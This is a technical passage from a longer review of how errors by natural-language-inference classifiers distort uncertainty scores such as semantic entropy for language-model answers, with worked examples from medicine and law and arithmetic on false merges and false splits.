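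Grewal and colleagues also tested how often semantic entropy rejects correct answers. On real search questions, they set each score's threshold to maximize the difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers accepted. Semantic entropy accepted 56–67% of the correct answers from three small models, while a score based on sentence embeddings accepted 74–78%. They take this as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. However, the embedding score also accepted more wrong answers (22–33%, against 17–23%), so part of the gap comes from a more lenient threshold. After subtracting the share of wrong answers accepted, the embedding score's advantage was 3 to 7 percentage points.

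### Long answers and truncation

Longer answers have more room for optional details and differences in wording, so they are less likely to pass the bidirectional test. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, measured this with ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B. On SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia passages, average answer length and the number of groups had a Spearman correlation of 0.83. Some of this correlation could be because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more disagreement.

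If all ten answers end up in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum, whether the answers are close paraphrases or have nothing in common. All such questions tie, so the score's AUROC among them is 0.5. The version that uses token probabilities still varies, but it becomes much like the ordinary entropy it was meant to improve on. Nguyen and colleagues' alternative compares all the answers without grouping them. Its AUROC on SQuAD was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's, and the gap was larger on questions where the answers formed many groups.

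The "long" answers here are still short. Across Nguyen and colleagues' five question sets, answers from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. Nguyen and colleagues also tested summaries and translations, where a simple measure of word overlap came second among the methods that need only the text, but it did much worse on questions.

Semantic entropy can work on longer answers. The answers in Farquhar and colleagues' study averaged 96 characters, and semantic entropy still predicted mistakes well with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The problem seems to be the combination of longer answers, a strict rule and a small classifier.

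Methods that score one sentence at a time have a different problem with length. Their premise can be a whole passage, while most premises in SNLI and MultiNLI are about one sentence long. Splitting the premise into sentences doesn't reliably help, since LUQ-Pair, which does this, has had mixed results.

Software may also cut off part of the text before the classifier sees it. In some of their experiments, Vashurin and colleagues limited each pair to 100 tokens, including the special tokens that mark where each text begins and ends. They used longest-first truncation, which removes tokens from whichever text is longer until the pair fits. With three special tokens, 97 are left for the two answers:

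| Original lengths | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| 30 and 40 | 30 and 40 |
| 20 and 120 | 20 and 77 |
| 80 and 80 | 48 and 49 |

Software normally removes tokens from the end. After truncation, two 80-token accounts of a football match that differ only in the final score would look identical and be falsely merged. In sentence-level scoring, the same limit would cut a 200-token premise paired with a 25-token sentence to its first 72 tokens, so a sentence supported by the rest of the premise would look unsupported.

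The limit probably had little effect on Vashurin and colleagues' results, because they studied short factual answers. But it would be a serious problem for biographies, and it would not be visible in the scores. Anyone reusing an NLI pipeline should check the maximum input length and count how many pairs exceed it.

### Shortcuts from the training data

An NLI classifier can get many labels right without comparing the two texts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reported that a simple classifier, given only the hypothesis, labeled about two thirds of SNLI's pairs correctly, compared with one third for guessing. Annotators asked to write a contradiction often used "nobody" or "not", so those words became a clue to the label.

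Entailment models also use word overlap as a clue. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" share every word but describe different events. A 2019 test set called HANS contained pairs like this, and models trained on MultiNLI labelled most of the non-entailments as entailments. In uncertainty scoring, this shortcut would merge answers with different meanings, since rival answers to a question often differ by only one word. Putting the same question in front of both answers increases the overlap.

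The reverse shortcut may matter more for generated answers. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) found that NLI models were strongly biased against entailment when the two texts shared few words. That would help explain why classifiers separate "Paris" from a full sentence about the capital of France, and separate refusals that are worded differently.

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) added irrelevant phrases such as "and false is not true" to existing pairs, which lowered accuracy even though the correct labels stayed the same. Systems of the time also did badly on its pairs that required reasoning about quantities. Numbers are difficult because a small change in the text may or may not create a contradiction. "About 300 metres" is compatible with 304 metres, but 1998 is not compatible with 1989.

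These test sets are old, and newer models have improved on many of them. *MERGE* (2025) is a more recent test of this kind, and checks how well NLI models generalise when small expressions in the text change. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy on a negation test called ScoNe-NLI for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two models older than DeBERTa. But the models had first been fine-tuned on ScoNe-NLI's own training examples. The result therefore shows that networks of this size can learn to handle negation, but it doesn't show that an off-the-shelf checkpoint used to score uncertainty already does.

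*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tested 150 SNLI pairs that combined negation with word overlap. A model with standard training got 78.9% right, and one trained to rely less on shortcuts got 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The test may also fail to catch a model that treats words like "not" and "nobody" as signs of contradiction. The SNLI examples printed in the paper include four hypotheses with a negative word, and such a model would get them all right because all four are contradictions.

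Code gives a clear example of false merges. *Functional Entropy* (2026) used an NLI classifier to group programs that language models had written for the same task. For Python and SQL, the classifier put all the programs in one group on more than 80% of tasks. Semantic entropy was therefore almost always zero and predicted errors at close to chance level. Grouping the programs by what they do produced many more groups. One likely reason is that programs for the same task share most of their words and symbols, while a bug may be a single character. The classifier's training data also contained nothing like code.

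### People's judgements of consistency

Most studies grade these scores by how well they predict mistakes, which does not directly test whether they measure agreement between answers. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, instead had 2,976 participants rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, from 0 to 5. The pairs came from ten answers to each of 100 prompts. Half the prompts were from CoQA and half were from real conversations with chatbots.

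Extra detail matters much less under the participants' instructions than under bidirectional entailment. A rating of 4 means that only unimportant details differ. In the example, one sentence says that Qatar hosted the World Cup in December 2022 and the other gives only the year. This is almost the same as the BSkyB case, which the strict rule treats as two separate meanings.

Wu and colleagues first compared the ratings of individual pairs with four automatic measures. Three compare words or their vector representations, and the fourth compares sentence embeddings. None uses an NLI classifier, but the results show how the difficulty varies with the type of answer. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the four measures.

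| Model and prompts | Average answer length | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CoQA | 19 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CoQA | 19 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, real conversations | 37 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, real conversations | 46 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Mistral 7B, CoQA | 49 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, real conversations | 134 | 0.51–0.57 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the measures did worse on real conversations than on CoQA. Answer length may be part of the reason, because Mistral's CoQA answers were unusually long and the correlations for them were also low. With only six combinations of model and prompts, the effect of length is hard to separate from that of open-ended questions.

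Wu and colleagues then gave each answer a consistency score based on its average similarity to the other nine. The embedding measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with the scores from people's ratings. Semantic entropy, using a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI, did worse. Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it gives all ten answers to a question the same score. But the embedding measure also had a higher correlation when they compared one score per prompt, which removes that disadvantage.

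A weighted combination of 16 scores computed from the model's logits did about as well as the embedding measure, without comparing any answers. However, Wu and colleagues fitted the weights to the human ratings, an advantage that semantic entropy did not have.

People's ratings are not perfectly reliable either. When Wu and colleagues showed 20 participants pairs of identical answers, 17 gave the top rating of 5, but the other three gave 4, 3 and 0. The main study reduced this noise by collecting at least five ratings for each pair and dropping the highest and lowest.

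## Distinctions that general models miss in specialised fields

In medicine, law and science, it can take specialist training to tell whether two answers differ in meaning. Li and Du point out that a model's answers to a medical question may differ only subtly in diagnosis or treatment, and that different answers to a legal question can imply different obligations. Specialists also sometimes use entirely different words for the same thing.

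One letter in a mutation's name can determine whether the cancer drug sotorasib is the right treatment. G12C and G12D are mutations at the same position in KRAS, a protein that drives many cancers when mutated. G12C puts the amino acid cysteine at that position, while G12D puts aspartic acid there. Sotorasib works by binding to the cysteine, so it is the wrong drug for a tumour with G12D.

### Small differences and synonyms

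The table includes pairs of answers that are worded similarly but differ in meaning, and pairs that are worded differently but mean the same thing. Only the KRAS answers come from a real model, as reported in Farquhar and colleagues' paper. The other pairs are invented, and the last column gives a mistake a classifier could make, not a measured output.

| First answer | Second answer | Same meaning? | Possible mistake |
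|---|---|---|---|
| It targets KRAS G12C. | It targets KRAS G12D. | no | false merge |
| Give 0.5 mg twice a day. | Give 5 mg twice a day. | no | false merge |
| The tenant may give notice in writing. | The tenant shall give notice in writing. | no | false merge |
| The patient takes hydroxyzine. | The patient takes hydralazine. | no | false merge |
| The patient takes Coumadin. | The patient takes warfarin. | yes | false split |
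| She has a history of high blood pressure. | She has a h/o HTN. | yes | false split |

Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine and hydralazine lowers blood pressure, so if an NLI model treats answers naming them as equivalent, the language model looks more certain than it is. Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin, so treating those two answers as different makes the language model look less certain than it is. An NLI model that relies on word overlap would tend to make the first error.

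The pair about notice is difficult for another reason. In a contract, "may" gives permission and "shall" normally creates a duty. A duty to give written notice implies permission to give it, so the "shall" sentence entails the "may" sentence, but not the reverse. The strict two-way rule would separate them, but Farquhar and colleagues' looser rule for biographies needs entailment in only one direction, so it would merge them even if the classifier made no mistakes.

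These examples also test the assumption that the classifier does not need the language model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues are right that it can compare two answers without information about which is correct, but it needs some knowledge of the subject to tell whether the difference between them matters. A classifier with no knowledge of drugs could treat every new name as a new drug, which would correctly separate hydroxyzine from hydralazine but wrongly separate Coumadin from warfarin. If it instead treated similar spellings as the same drug, it would merge hydroxyzine with hydralazine and still separate Coumadin from warfarin.

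### Clinical notes

Romanov and Shivade (2018) introduced MedNLI, the best-known test of entailment in medicine, in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*. They built it in much the same way as SNLI, using sentences from the medical histories in anonymised hospital notes as premises. For each premise, a clinician wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Four clinicians produced 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises in six weeks.

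The instructions asked annotators to use their medical knowledge as well as the sentence. For "Patient has type II diabetes", the example of a true statement is that the patient has a chronic condition, and the false one is that their insulin levels are normal without medication. In another example, the premise lists raised ALT, AST and lactate, and the hypothesis is that the patient has "abnormal lfts". The premise entails the hypothesis, but only a reader who knows that ALT and AST are liver function tests can tell.

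Even clinicians did not always agree on the labels. When two radiologists labelled each other's pairs in a pilot study, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about whether a statement was definitely or only possibly true, because one would think of what is generally true while the other would think of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying.

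Romanov and Shivade trained three neural networks on MedNLI. They also trained versions only on general pairs, from either SNLI or one of five MultiNLI genres. They tested all the versions on the same 1,422 clinical pairs, where guessing would get 33.3% right.

| Network | Trained on MedNLI | Trained on general pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 70.2% | 44.5–48.6% |
| InferSent | 73.5% | 44.4–49.3% |
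| ESIM | 73.1% | 46.9–51.7% |

Models trained only on general pairs scored 21 to 29 percentage points lower than models trained on MedNLI. Training on general pairs first and then on MedNLI was at most 2.4 points better than training on MedNLI alone.

Medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap. As in SNLI, the annotators left clues to the labels in their sentences, and a network can learn MedNLI's clues only by training on MedNLI. Romanov and Shivade found that a classifier given only the hypothesis reached an F1 score of 61.9. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but 61.9 is well above the accuracy of any network that read both sentences after general training. The clinical training may have taught the networks how these clinicians wrote false statements as well as what the abbreviations mean.

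The mistakes that remained are useful because they show what the networks found difficult. Romanov and Shivade give these examples, among others:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CP or fevers | Patient has no angina | neutral | entailment |
| WBC 12, Hct 41. | WBC slightly elevated | contradiction | entailment |
| The infant emerged with spontaneous cry. | The infant was still born. | entailment | contradiction |
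| EKG showed T-wave depression in V3-5 | Patient has a normal EKG | neutral | contradiction |

An entailment model that fails to match "CP" with "chest pain" could separate two answers that agree. Recognising a white blood cell count (WBC) of 12 as slightly elevated requires knowledge of the normal range. The mistake about the infant could contribute to grouping answers that differ in meaning. The mistake about the EKG would affect a similarity score based on 1 − p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of contradiction, because that score counts a neutral pair as agreement. It would not affect semantic entropy, which separates both neutral and contradictory answers.

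Most of the networks' errors confused entailment with neutral. These errors matter because bidirectional entailment depends on that distinction. But MedNLI doesn't directly measure how well a classifier groups answers. Its premises average 20 tokens and its hypotheses 5.8, so most of its entailments probably hold in only one direction, and few of its pairs are two wordings of the same answer.

The networks are also much older than the classifiers researchers now use for uncertainty. *Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (2019) tested BERT, a transformer that preceded DeBERTa, and BioBERT, a version with further training on biomedical text. BioBERT did better on MedNLI, while BERT did better on general pairs such as those in MultiNLI, where it scored 83.5% to BioBERT's 81.2%. The best results on MedNLI came from training BioBERT on SNLI, then MultiNLI, then MedNLI, so general pairs helped as preparation for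 clinical training but not as a substitute for it.

### Newer tests in medicine, science and law

*HealMed* (2026) tested current language models on MedNLI without giving them any examples. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, labelled 88.7% of the English pairs correctly, 15 points above the best network that Romanov and Shivade trained on MedNLI alone. A model can evidently learn enough medicine from general text to do well on these pairs. But Gemma is far larger than DeBERTa and was trained on far more text, so its score doesn't show how well DeBERTa would do.

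Gemma got only 66.7% on BioNLI, *HealMed*'s other entailment test. BioNLI pairs the evidence in a biomedical abstract with either the real conclusion or an altered one, such as one that reverses the roles of two molecules. These alterations resemble the G12C problem more than a clinician's new sentence does, because most of the words stay the same. Two more capable models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, got only 79.3% and 78.0%. *HealMed*'s scores are all multiples of 1/150, so each test probably had 150 pairs, which would give these figures a margin of error of about 7 points.

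*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for small classifiers. To choose training examples for a medical chatbot, the researchers used an NLI model to check whether the chatbot's existing answers agreed with the reference answers. On 100 medical answer pairs that they labelled by hand, three sizes of DeBERTa-v3 trained on MultiNLI scored 79%, 85% and 89%. With only 100 pairs, the true accuracy of the model that scored 89% could easily be anywhere from 81% to 94%. Even so, these general classifiers did much better than the general networks of 2018, and the test text resembles what an uncertainty score has to compare.

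Zhong and colleagues' published examples suggest why. One question asks which nerve controls the muscle that raises the eyelid. The answers are "the III (Oculomotor) nerve", "the Third Cranial Nerve (Oculomotor Nerve)" and "the oculomotor nerve (CN III)". All of them, and the reference answer, include the word "oculomotor", so the classifier could match them without knowing that CN III is another name for the same nerve.

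Another question asks where in the kidney's filtering units about 20% of potassium reabsorption occurs, and the reference answer is the thick ascending limb. Of the chatbot's five printed answers, three give the proximal convoluted tubule and two give the distal convoluted tubule. Rejecting all five is fairly easy because none mentions an ascending limb, but measuring the chatbot's uncertainty is harder because the classifier has to separate "proximal" from "distal" in otherwise almost identical sentences. Zhong and colleagues compute an entropy over groups of answers, but the example does not show how the classifier grouped these.

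Scientific test sets are harder to relate to uncertainty measurement because their labels differ. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) classifies pairs of sentences from research articles as entailment, reasoning, contrasting or neutral. Two findings can contrast without contradicting each other, so a general classifier's three labels do not map onto these four. The benchmark also tests how well models trained on other scientific pairs transfer to new fields. It does not test general models, so its finding that the task remains challenging is only indirect evidence about an off-the-shelf model.

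In law, the standard test set is ContractNLI, from 2021. The task is to decide whether each of 607 non-disclosure agreements entails, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 fixed statements. The premise is a whole contract, which is usually too long for DeBERTa to process at once. A classifier could therefore score low because of the contracts' length as much as their legal language, and a high score would not show that it can distinguish "may" from "shall" in two short answers. The argument that general models miss legal distinctions is therefore based more on reasoning about examples than on measurement.

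### Grouping answers about women's health

An entailment test can be hard without mattering much for uncertainty, so studies that compute the uncertainty score itself are useful. *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions for membership of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and had GPT-4o answer each ten times.

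Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own wording was. The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, reports the same results for 1,670 questions instead of 1,644. Semantic entropy also had a higher AUROC than perplexity on both parts of the exam, with 0.77 against 0.66 on Part One, which mostly tests factual knowledge, and 0.73 against 0.59 on Part Two, which mostly tests clinical reasoning.

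Three specialists then checked the groups for 105 of the questions and found that the grouping had succeeded for only 30%. They counted it as a success only if all the answers in each group had the same meaning and no two groups shared a meaning, so one misplaced answer out of ten was enough to fail. If all 45 pairs had to be judged correctly and errors were independent, an accuracy of 97.4% per pair would produce a success rate of 30%. Errors are unlikely to be independent, so 97.4% is not an estimate of the real accuracy, but a judge could get most pairs right and still have a success rate of 30%. Penny-Dimri and colleagues do not report false merges and false splits separately.

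The judge behind this result was apparently a language model rather than an NLI classifier. Penny-Dimri and colleagues do not name it, but they set its temperature to 0, a setting for models that generate text, and they say that "the LLM itself" scored correctness, using the same bidirectional entailment test. If this reading is right, the study shows that grouping specialist answers is difficult even for a model much larger than DeBERTa, but it does not show how DeBERTa would have done.

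Using entailment both to group answers and to label them as correct or incorrect can also make semantic entropy look more accurate than it is. Suppose GPT-4o gives the right answer ten times in different words, and the judge fails to recognise any of them as equivalent, so the entropy is at its maximum. If the judge also fails to match the answers to the reference, they count as wrong, and semantic entropy appears to have correctly predicted an error. The scoring rules make this more likely because they treat the answer as incorrect whenever two or more groups tie for largest, as they would here. The researchers tried three other definitions of correctness, and the AUROC did not change significantly, but all three still relied on entailment with the reference answer.

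The specialists' own judgements of correctness avoid some of this circularity. With these labels, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 and perplexity had 0.57. The table shows how often the answers were correct for each number of groups they formed.

| Groups | Largest group, judged by specialists | Largest group, judged by entailment | Lowest-perplexity answer, judged by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
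| 1 | 90% | 86% | 57% |
| 2 | 11% | 32% | 37% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% | 11% |

The fall from 90% to 11% explains the near-perfect AUROC, but it is suspiciously steep. One false split can easily produce two groups, and the largest group should then still be correct. The specialists may have been unable to count a group as correct if it mixed several meanings. The figures for a single group are also hard to reconcile. The lowest-perplexity answer belongs to that group, yet the specialists rated it correct much less often than the group as a whole.

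The scores of 0.97 and 0.57 are hard to compare directly because semantic entropy was used to predict whether the largest group was correct, while perplexity was used to predict whether the lowest-perplexity answer was correct, and the specialists' ratings of the two were very different. The sample is also small, since the percentages imply that only 21 of the 105 questions produced a single group and that the largest group was correct for 19 of them.

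Perplexity is also a fairly weak baseline. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared several scores on medical licensing exams. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity had an AUC of 0.77, while the probability of the answer token had an AUC of 0.84. Penny-Dimri and colleagues' main result is still good evidence that imperfect groups can provide a useful signal on specialist questions. It is weaker evidence that semantic entropy is the best available score, and it doesn't show how much the score would improve if the grouping were more accurate.

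### SelfCheckGPT on difficult science questions

In *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) collected 742 difficult yes-or-no questions, mostly in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For 232 of them, science has no settled answer, so the correct response was "I do not know". Three OpenAI models answered the questions and wrote a passage explaining each answer. The researchers scored these passages with SelfCheckGPT-NLI, using ten extra samples and an off-the-shelf NLI classifier, a DeBERTa-v3-base model trained on MultiNLI.

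SelfCheckGPT's scores did not distinguish GPT-4 Turbo from GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 Turbo answered 64.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo 57.6%. The scores showed more inconsistency for an older model, text-davinci-003, which answered 54.8% correctly. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that SelfCheckGPT is ineffective at detecting incorrect reasoning by strong models on such questions.

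Their evidence does not show that the classifier got the science wrong, because they compared the distribution of scores between models. The usual test compares the scores of a model's right answers with those of its wrong ones. A score could separate right answers from wrong ones well within each model and still have similar averages for both models.

Replacing the classifier did not help either. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the passages instead, it gave more low scores, which indicate fewer signs of invention, to its own passages than to GPT-4 Turbo's. BERTScore, computed with sentence embeddings, also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest average. The main text and the appendix differ on whether the BERTScore differences were statistically significant, but neither reports a result that favours the more accurate model. Since three such different methods all failed to identify that model, the classifier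 is unlikely to be the main problem.

Repeated errors are a more likely explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's yes-or-no answers varied less between samples than those of the other 15 models in the study, even though it got about a third of the questions wrong. It was right on only 43% of the questions with no settled answer. The passages behind such repeated errors probably agree with one another, so a better entailment judge would not detect them.

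### Diseases and biomedical questions

Other results suggest that general classifiers transfer to medicine quite well. Zhang and colleagues repeated their LUQ experiment with the same general classifier, using descriptions of 180 diseases instead of biographies. The table gives the Pearson correlations between uncertainty and factuality for the two models they tested on both diseases and biographies. BERTScore here measures the similarity of whole answers.

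| Score | GPT-3.5, biographies | GPT-3.5, diseases | Yi-34B, biographies | Yi-34B, diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | −0.713 | −0.673 | −0.738 | −0.705 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | −0.651 | −0.590 | −0.703 | −0.651 |
| BERTScore | −0.678 | −0.418 | −0.701 | −0.636 |
| Eigenvalue score | −0.303 | −0.388 | −0.490 | −0.406 |

LUQ's correlation weakened by only 0.040 for GPT-3.5 and 0.033 for Yi. With 180 diseases, the 95% confidence interval around −0.673 runs from about −0.58 to −0.75, so drops this small could be due to chance. The correlation for BERTScore, which does not judge entailment, weakened by 0.260 for GPT-3.5 and 0.065 for Yi. If medical vocabulary were a special problem for the NLI classifier, we would expect LUQ to weaken more than BERTScore.

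This test hardly depends on fine distinctions, because LUQ averages over every sentence of a long answer. A wrong dose could barely affect the correlation, even if it mattered more to a patient than everything else in the answer.

The choice of diseases also makes the task easier. Zhang and colleagues sampled 36 from each of five bands of popularity, based on Wikipedia page views, and replaced unsuitable entries with diseases that were more clearly defined and better documented. The most popular band includes diabetes and HIV/AIDS, and the least popular includes pinguecula, a growth on the white of the eye. As with the biographies, a score can do well just because a model's descriptions vary more for obscure subjects.

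The other main favourable evidence comes from BioASQ, a set of life-science questions. It was one of the five question sets in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment, where semantic entropy predicted mistakes well. They say that the method works "without previous domain knowledge", meaning that it needs no labelled examples from the field. However, their entailment judge, GPT-3.5, had learned a good deal of biology from its training text. The result is good evidence for semantic entropy on biomedical questions, but it does not support the assumption that the judge needs no knowledge of biology.

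The BioASQ example that Farquhar and colleagues print is also easy to group, because a reader with no training in biology can see that the answers about STARD10 differ. The sotorasib answers would be a much better test, but the paper uses them to explain what an arbitrary error is, and does not show how GPT-3.5 or DeBERTa grouped them.

BioASQ may contain many or very few questions whose answers differ by one letter or number. An average over the whole set can hide a classifier's errors on these questions. If they make up 5% of the set and the classifier gets them all wrong, its average can still be high if it does well on the other 95%.

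*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) provides a further hint that these benchmarks do not demand much precision. The paper replaces DeBERTa's entailment judgements with groups based on sentence embeddings and tests the result on the same five question sets, including BioASQ. It reports limited loss of performance overall and improvements in several settings. Embeddings mainly capture what a sentence is about, so they would probably place "It targets KRAS G12C" very close to "It targets KRAS G12D". If many questions depended on such pairs, performance should have fallen further.

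This is only a hint, because Raveendran and colleagues also chose two grouping thresholds separately for each combination of model and question set, using answers already marked right or wrong. A stricter threshold could make up for some of the missing precision.

None of these studies shows that a general NLI model caused a success or failure in a specialised field. The women's health study apparently used a language model as the judge rather than an NLI model. Bajpai and colleagues did not measure how well the scores ranked individual errors, and Zhang and colleagues did not check the classifier's judgements on medical sentences. Zhong and colleagues checked such judgements but did not measure how they affected an uncertainty score.

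A direct test would keep the questions, sampled answers and correctness labels fixed and change only the entailment model. Hoche and colleagues made a similar change on general questions and saw a large improvement. In medicine or law, specialists would also need to label which answers are equivalent. The questions would need enough pairs like G12C and G12D, which a model might wrongly merge, and Coumadin and warfarin, which it might wrongly split, to measure the two errors separately.

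## How entailment errors change the uncertainty score

When an entailment model confuses 5 mg with 50 mg or fails to match Coumadin with warfarin, the effect on the uncertainty score is predictable with simple arithmetic. It depends on whether the method averages support scores or groups answers, and on whether the entailment model repeats the mistake.

### Averaged support scores

Suppose a share s of the samples truly supports a sentence. The entailment model wrongly reports support for a share a of the samples that don't give it, and misses support in a share b of the samples that do. The supporting samples contribute (1 − b)s to the average and the others contribute a(1 − s), so the expected score is

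a(1 − s) + (1 − b)s = a + (1 − a − b)s

With a perfect entailment model, a and b are zero and the expected score is s. Errors raise the lowest expected score from 0 to a, lower the highest from 1 to 1 − b, and bring the scores in between closer together. The table compares a well-supported sentence with a doubtful one.

| Error rates | Score when s = 0.9 | Score when s = 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
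| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| a = 0.05, b = 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Real classifiers output probabilities, but the formula still works if *a* is the average support score of the samples that don't support the sentence, and *b* is 1 minus the average score of those that do. Two-way normalisation can make *a* very large. One of the earlier neutral examples scored 0.73, so an invented detail could score 0.73 even if it appears in no other sample.

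If a and b are the same for every sentence and add up to less than 1, a sentence with more true support still has a higher expected score. But the level of true support that a fixed threshold corresponds to depends on a and b. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would flag the doubtful sentence in the first two rows but miss it in the third, where a sentence's expected score is below 0.6 only if its true support is below 0.4. A threshold chosen on biographies can therefore be wrong for drug doses, even if the classifier ranks sentences correctly in both.

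The smaller gap also makes the ranking less reliable, because each score comes from a limited number of samples. With ten samples, yes-or-no judgements and independent errors, the better-supported sentence ranks higher about 98% of the time in the first row and 85% in the third, counting ties as half. With about 40 samples, the third row would also reach 98%.

Taking more samples often fails to fix this, because real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier normally gives the same output for the same pair of texts. If the sentence says "5 mg" and half the samples say "50 mg", the classifier makes almost the same comparison for each of those samples. If it treats the two doses as equivalent, a is close to 1 for this sentence, and the score is close to 1 with ten samples or a thousand.

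An overall error rate of 40% can therefore mean that the classifier is almost always wrong about some questions and almost always right about others. When error rates vary like this, even the expected scores can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose one question is about a dose, with s = 0.5, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and another is about a drug with several names, with s = 0.9, a = 0.05 and b = 0.4. The expected scores are 0.65 for the dose and 0.545 for the drug, so the less reliable answer looks better supported.

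These errors are harder to see when the score is averaged over a long answer. If a false match raises the support for one of ten sentences from 0.5 to 1, the score for the whole answer rises by only 0.05.

Methods that skip neutral sentences can also miss false ones. Luo and colleagues warn that a general classifier may mistake a contradiction for a neutral addition in medical or legal text. Their method might then calculate the answer's score without the false sentence.

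### Grouped answers

Grouping errors can change semantic entropy abruptly, because two answers are either in the same group or not. The table uses discrete semantic entropy with ten samples.

| True meanings of the ten answers | Mistake | Correct entropy | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five "5 mg", five "50 mg" | false merge | 0.693 | 0 |
| Eight "5 mg", two "50 mg" | false merge | 0.500 | 0 |
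| Ten equivalent answers | one answer split off | 0 | 0.325 |
| Five "Coumadin", five "warfarin" | false split between the names | 0 | 0.693 |

The last row has the same entropy as a real disagreement between two doses. As with averaged scores, drawing more samples doesn't help, because each new answer uses one of the same two names and joins the group for that name.

The two-way entailment test makes false splits more likely. If the classifier misses a true entailment 10% of the time in each direction, and the misses are independent, it detects both entailments with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the test fails for 19% of equivalent pairs. If the misses always happened together, the test would fail for 10%.

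The chance of at least one such failure grows with the number of answers. For ten equivalent answers to form a single group, the first must match each of the other nine. If each match succeeds with probability 0.81 and errors are independent, this happens only 15% of the time (0.81^9). In the other 85% of cases, the entropy is above zero even though all ten answers mean the same thing. The true failure rate is probably lower, since some answers will be word for word the same and easy to match.

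Requiring entailment in both directions reduces false merges. If the classifier wrongly reports entailment 10% of the time in each direction, and the errors are independent, only 1% of pairs with different meanings would be merged. But when two answers are as similar as "Give 5 mg" and "Give 50 mg", a classifier that makes this error in one direction will probably make it in the other. The false merge rate for such pairs could be close to 10%, so requiring both directions helps least with the pairs most likely to be merged by mistake.

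### Which error is more dangerous

If a system answers only when uncertainty is low, a false merge is more dangerous than a false split. A false merge lets an unreliable answer through, whereas a false split usually makes the system withhold an answer it could have given.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and answers only when the entropy is zero. The samples agree for 800 questions, where the answer is right 95% of the time, and disagree for the other 200, where it is right 40% of the time.

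| Entailment model | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| Falsely merges the answers to 20% of the inconsistent questions | 840 | 64 | 7.6% |
| Falsely splits the answers to 20% of the consistent questions | 640 | 32 | 5.0% |

The false splits make the system give 160 fewer answers but leave its error rate unchanged. The false merges add 24 wrong answers, which a stricter threshold can't remove because their entropy is zero, the lowest possible value.

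False splits can still do harm indirectly. If a system refuses too often, its operators may raise the threshold to 0.4 so that one falsely split answer out of ten no longer causes a refusal. The system would then also answer when nine samples give 5 mg and one gives 50 mg, since the entropy is 0.325 in both cases. If people review every withheld answer, many false alarms leave them less time for the answers that were rightly withheld.

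### When one model both groups and marks the answers

Researchers often calculate AUROC with an automatic judge deciding which answers are correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what the judge's mistakes do to the result. Let p be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

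measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With p and q both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.74. AUROC is compressed in the same way as averaged support scores, so every method looks worse, but on average their order stays the same.

If the judge's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low, and the ranking of the methods can change. Using one entailment model both to group the samples and to judge the final answer can easily create such a relationship. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 5 mg, and a model answers "5 mg" in half its samples and "50 mg" in the other half, then gives "50 mg" as its final answer. An entailment model that can't tell the two doses apart puts all the samples in one group, so the entropy is zero. It also marks "50 mg" as correct when comparing it with the reference answer, so the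 evaluation counts the answer as both confident and correct.

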